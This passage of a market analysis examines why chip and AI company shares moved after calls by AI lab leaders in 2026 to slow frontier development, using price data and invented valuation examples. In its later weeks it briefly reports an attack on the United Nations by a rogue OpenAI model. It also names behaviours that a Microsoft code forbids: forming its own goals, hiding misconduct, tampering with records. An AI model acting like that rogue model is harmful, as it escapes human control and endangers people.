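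The table gives closing moves unless it says otherwise. The hyperscalers' figures are from Roytburg, writing at about 11:30 New York time. Oracle's is from 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026), and SoftBank's and Adobe's are from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The sector and S&P 500 figures are from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

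| Company or index | Move on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Corning (optical fibre) | −13.7% |
| SoftBank (major investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% |
| Arm (chip designs) | −9.7% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| Oracle | About −4% (early trading) |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Amazon | About −1.6% (late morning) |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Meta | About +1.4% (late morning) |
| Microsoft | +1.6% (late morning) |
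| Alphabet | Almost +2% (late morning) |
| Communication services sector | +2.8% |
| Adobe (software) | +5.3% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +13.9% |

Alphabet and Meta are by far the largest companies in the communication services sector, which closed 2.8% higher, so at least one of them probably gained more in the afternoon. The technology sector closed 1.7% lower, but it includes Nvidia and most other chipmakers as well as Microsoft, so its fall is weak evidence of how Microsoft's shares moved.

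Investors had other bad news that day. Brent crude neared $110 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut an important pipeline, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua, while *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) put the figure at about 92%. Bank of America's shares fell 5.1% after its chief executive gave a disappointing forecast for investment-banking fees and trading revenue.

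This news explains only part of the fall in chip shares. Oil ended the day only 1% higher. The bond yield closed at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday, and traders had already expected the rate rise. Higher yields should also have hurt the hyperscalers, which are borrowing heavily, yet three of the four rose. Assuming chip shares usually move twice as much as the S&P 500, the market's decline accounts for about one percentage point of the chip index's 5.9% fall, which leaves an abnormal return of about −5%.

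Some of the individual falls are harder to attribute. Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which delayed a possible windfall for SoftBank. Oracle was also starting a new round of layoffs.

### Why suppliers fell so far when nobody had cancelled an order

Slower growth can hurt some suppliers badly even if nobody stops building. Suppose chip factories can make 100 units a year and plan to expand to 130, which requires machines for 30 more units. If they expand to only 120, they make 8% fewer chips than planned but buy a third fewer machines. The share price falls on 14 September roughly fit this pattern. Teradyne, which makes equipment for testing chips, lost 13.3%, and the machine makers Lam Research and Applied Materials lost more than 8% and more than 7% respectively, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁* (2026). Nvidia,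 which sells chips, lost 3.4%.

The same article distinguishes between slower model releases, slower growth in training runs and cuts to data-centre capex. Slower releases would only delay some revenue, whereas capex cuts would threaten orders and profits throughout the supply chain. Amodei's proposal was closest to the first two. Morgan Stanley nevertheless thought that a voluntary slowdown would directly lower expectations of future demand for training capacity, according to 金融界's *三家AI实验室呼吁放缓模型迭代* (2026). The research firm Bernstein replied that slowing down was not the same as cutting spending on computing.

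Bernstein's argument is reasonable for 2026 and 2027, when customers are waiting for capacity and hyperscalers have already ordered much of their equipment. Morgan Stanley was talking about demand in later years, for which the companies have signed fewer contracts. Share prices reflect many years of expected profit, so chip shares could fall sharply on Monday without investors expecting any company to miss its current capex forecast.

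### How likely investors thought a slowdown was

If investors learn that a harmful event has become more likely, the price should fall by roughly

fall = increase in probability × loss if the event happens

A 5% fall in chip shares could mean that investors thought a slowdown that would cut the shares' value by 20% had become 25 percentage points more likely. It could also mean a rise of about 12 points in the chance of a slowdown that would cut their value by 40%, or 8 points for a 60% cut. The price alone doesn't show which of these is right, but a 5% fall is hard to reconcile with a general belief that a severe slowdown was coming.

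Several analysts doubted that a slowdown was coming. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reports that Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the debate a significant new risk for the chip industry. He did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading AI laboratories had only recently launched large infrastructure investments. He also said that suppliers could meet investors' expectations only if the build-out went very well. When share prices depend on that assumption, even a small increase in doubt can lower them substantially.

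Investors also had a political reason for doubt. Amodei's second step needed government support, and President Trump rejected the idea on Monday, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice-President Vance warned that companies asking for regulation might be offering a Trojan horse. Speaker Mike Johnson, however, supported guardrails.

Still, investors didn't entirely dismiss the calls. Choe notes that several software stocks that rose that day had fallen earlier because investors feared AI-powered competitors. Intuit gained 5.5% and Autodesk 7.8%, which makes sense if investors thought those competitors might now improve more slowly. The jump in cybersecurity shares is weaker evidence, since a warning that AI could soon take over the internet is good for sales of security software whether or not anyone slows down.

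Investors could also suspect commercial motives behind the calls. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argued that an expensive race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was reportedly still planning to list its shares that autumn, so a slower race might have helped it show investors lower costs.

### Why three hyperscalers rose

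Gil Luria's explanation was that hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion before its fall in October. If its value was similar in September, a 2% gain was worth about $80 billion. If that gain came from investors becoming 10 percentage points more confident of a slowdown, the slowdown would have to be worth roughly $800 billion to Alphabet. That equals four years of capex at its 2026 rate, before subtracting any lost revenue. Savings alone could hardly justify that unless investors thought nearly all the spending was wasted.

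Amazon's fall is also awkward for Luria. It had the largest capex forecast of the four and so had the most to save.

Dan Ives's view that Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up fits the late-morning prices slightly better. Alphabet and Meta train models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and both rose. Amazon depends more on renting capacity to developers, particularly Anthropic, and could lose some of that growth if Anthropic slowed. But dependence on one developer cannot explain the whole pattern either, because Microsoft's shares rose even though OpenAI accounts for a large part of its backlog.

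If Ives was right, investors also had less reason to sell chip shares, because developers catching up would need chips. Many investors evidently did not follow his advice. He also noted that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

A more mundane explanation is that fund managers, who in July had called chips the market's most crowded trade, cut their chip holdings and moved some of the money into other large technology companies. That shift could have lifted Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft by a percentage point or two without anyone forming a view about the companies' capex.

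Erik Kratz thought a credible safety framework would make capex easier to finance over the longer term. "The buildout doesn't stop because the CEOs asked for guardrails," he said in Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). His main worry was that regulators would overreact.

Safety rules could make a data centre more valuable, as an invented example shows. The data centre will earn $1 billion in rent at the end of each of the next 20 years, and investors discount future payments at 8% a year. If each year carries a 3% chance that an AI accident leads to a permanent shutdown, the rent is worth about $7.8 billion today. If safety rules cut that chance to 1%, the rent is worth about $9.1 billion. Lenders would then finance the building on better terms, unless the rules also reduced the rent by more than about a seventh.

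Kratz's argument implies that a company might tell investors about a limited slowdown without frightening the people who finance its data centres. It gives much less reason to expect a calm reaction to an abrupt halt, which is close to what the lenders in his argument would fear.

### A joint slowdown and a lone halt

Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. A company that stopped alone would not have that protection, so the two cases should affect its share price very differently. The inequality from the start of this report helps to show the difference. All the numbers below are invented.

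| $ billion | The company halts alone | All its main rivals halt too |
|---|---|---|
| B, value of avoiding the danger | 20 | 50 |
| S, spending saved | 40 | 40 |
| R, reputational cost | 10 | 3 |
| C, cancellation cost | 10 | 20 |
| L, business lost | 60 | 12 |
| Case for halting, B + S − R − C − L | −20 | +55 |
| Effect on shareholders, S − R − C − L | −40 | +5 |

L changes the most, because customers have fewer rivals to move to. It does not fall to zero, since developers outside the agreement might carry on and some customers would buy less computing if models stopped improving. In an interview the day after the essay came out, Amodei said China might not join a slowdown by American companies.

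B rises because the main rivals would no longer create the same danger, and C rises because fewer companies would want the abandoned leases and chips.

R falls when the companies act together because investors spread the blame among them. If Microsoft alone withdrew its forecast, shareholders could compare it with Alphabet and ask why its managers had got the decision wrong. They couldn't make that comparison if all four companies withdrew their forecasts in the same week. They would also find the safety explanation easier to believe, because four companies are unlikely to discover weak demand at the same time and all use the same story to hide it.

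In this example, the company would halt with the others but not alone. Its shareholders would lose $40 billion if it halted alone and gain $5 billion if it halted with the others. The last row leaves out B because much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to people who own no shares in the company.

The rise in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft shares on 14 September is poor evidence that investors would accept one of them halting alone. The news made two outcomes more likely: a joint slowdown, and a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic while the hyperscalers carried on. It gave investors almost no reason to expect one hyperscaler to halt by itself. The shares could therefore have risen even if halting alone would have cost a company a tenth of its value.

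The prices are also weak evidence about R. None of the four companies withdrew its guidance that day. Suppose investors had seen an extra 5% chance that Alphabet would abandon its forecast, and that doing so would cost it $20 billion in lost reputation. The expected loss would have been $1 billion, or 0.025% of a $4 trillion company, which is too small to detect in a day's trading.

### The weeks that followed

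By Tuesday the S&P 500 was only about 2% below its record high, and the chip index was still up nearly 60% for the year. Monday's fall had wiped out roughly a seventh of that gain. Some investors compared the fall with the sell-off in early 2025, when a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised doubts about AI spending. Chip shares had recovered quickly from that sell-off.

US shares fell again two weeks later, on 28 September. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked the fall to the US-Iran war and to an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. On 15 October the chip index dropped 3.6% to its lowest level in nearly a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). The index must therefore have traded higher for most of the time since mid-September, so investors had not kept pushing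 chip shares down after Amodei's essay.

Prices over these weeks cannot show whether Monday's reaction was right. If an index typically moves 2.5% a day (again an assumption), it typically moves about 8% over ten trading days, which is more than the whole effect of the calls. War, interest rates and company results could easily have hidden a lasting change in how investors valued AI spending.

### What the companies told investors afterwards

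Microsoft published an interim safety code for its AI models on the same Monday as the sell-off. The code bars the models from forming their own goals, hiding misconduct or tampering with records of their actions. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said the company had been preparing the code for about five months, so it was not a response to Amodei. Microsoft plans to use it for models it starts developing in 2027.

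No hyperscaler lowered its October forecast for safety reasons. Microsoft's small cut reflected late deliveries, and Alphabet and Amazon promised more spending in 2027. Fitzgerald, who counts each company's mentions of superintelligence, found none by Alphabet or Amazon that quarter. In the passages Fitzgerald quotes, the two companies explain their spending by citing customer demand, revenue growth and the useful lives of equipment, and neither mentions a slowdown for safety.

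On Amazon's October call, six weeks after Amodei's essay, Andy Jassy dismissed the idea of spreading the company's capex over 25 years. This was the closest thing to an answer about pace, and the call gave investors little reason to think that Amazon was preparing for a slower build-out.

The companies may have seen no conflict between the proposal and their plans. Testing models for longer does not require fewer data centres, and outside evaluators need computing power too. But because the companies spoke confidently about 2027, they will have more to explain if a joint slowdown affects construction. They could have told investors in October that spending might depend on an industry agreement, a possibility that the heads of three AI developers had just made familiar.

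At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

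Under a law of this kind, managers of a company with published guidance could tell shareholders that the law had forced them to lower the forecast and that their American rivals faced the same limits. R would then be close to zero, and L would be much smaller than if the company halted alone. The company would still have to deal with its suppliers and with competitors in countries that had not passed the law.
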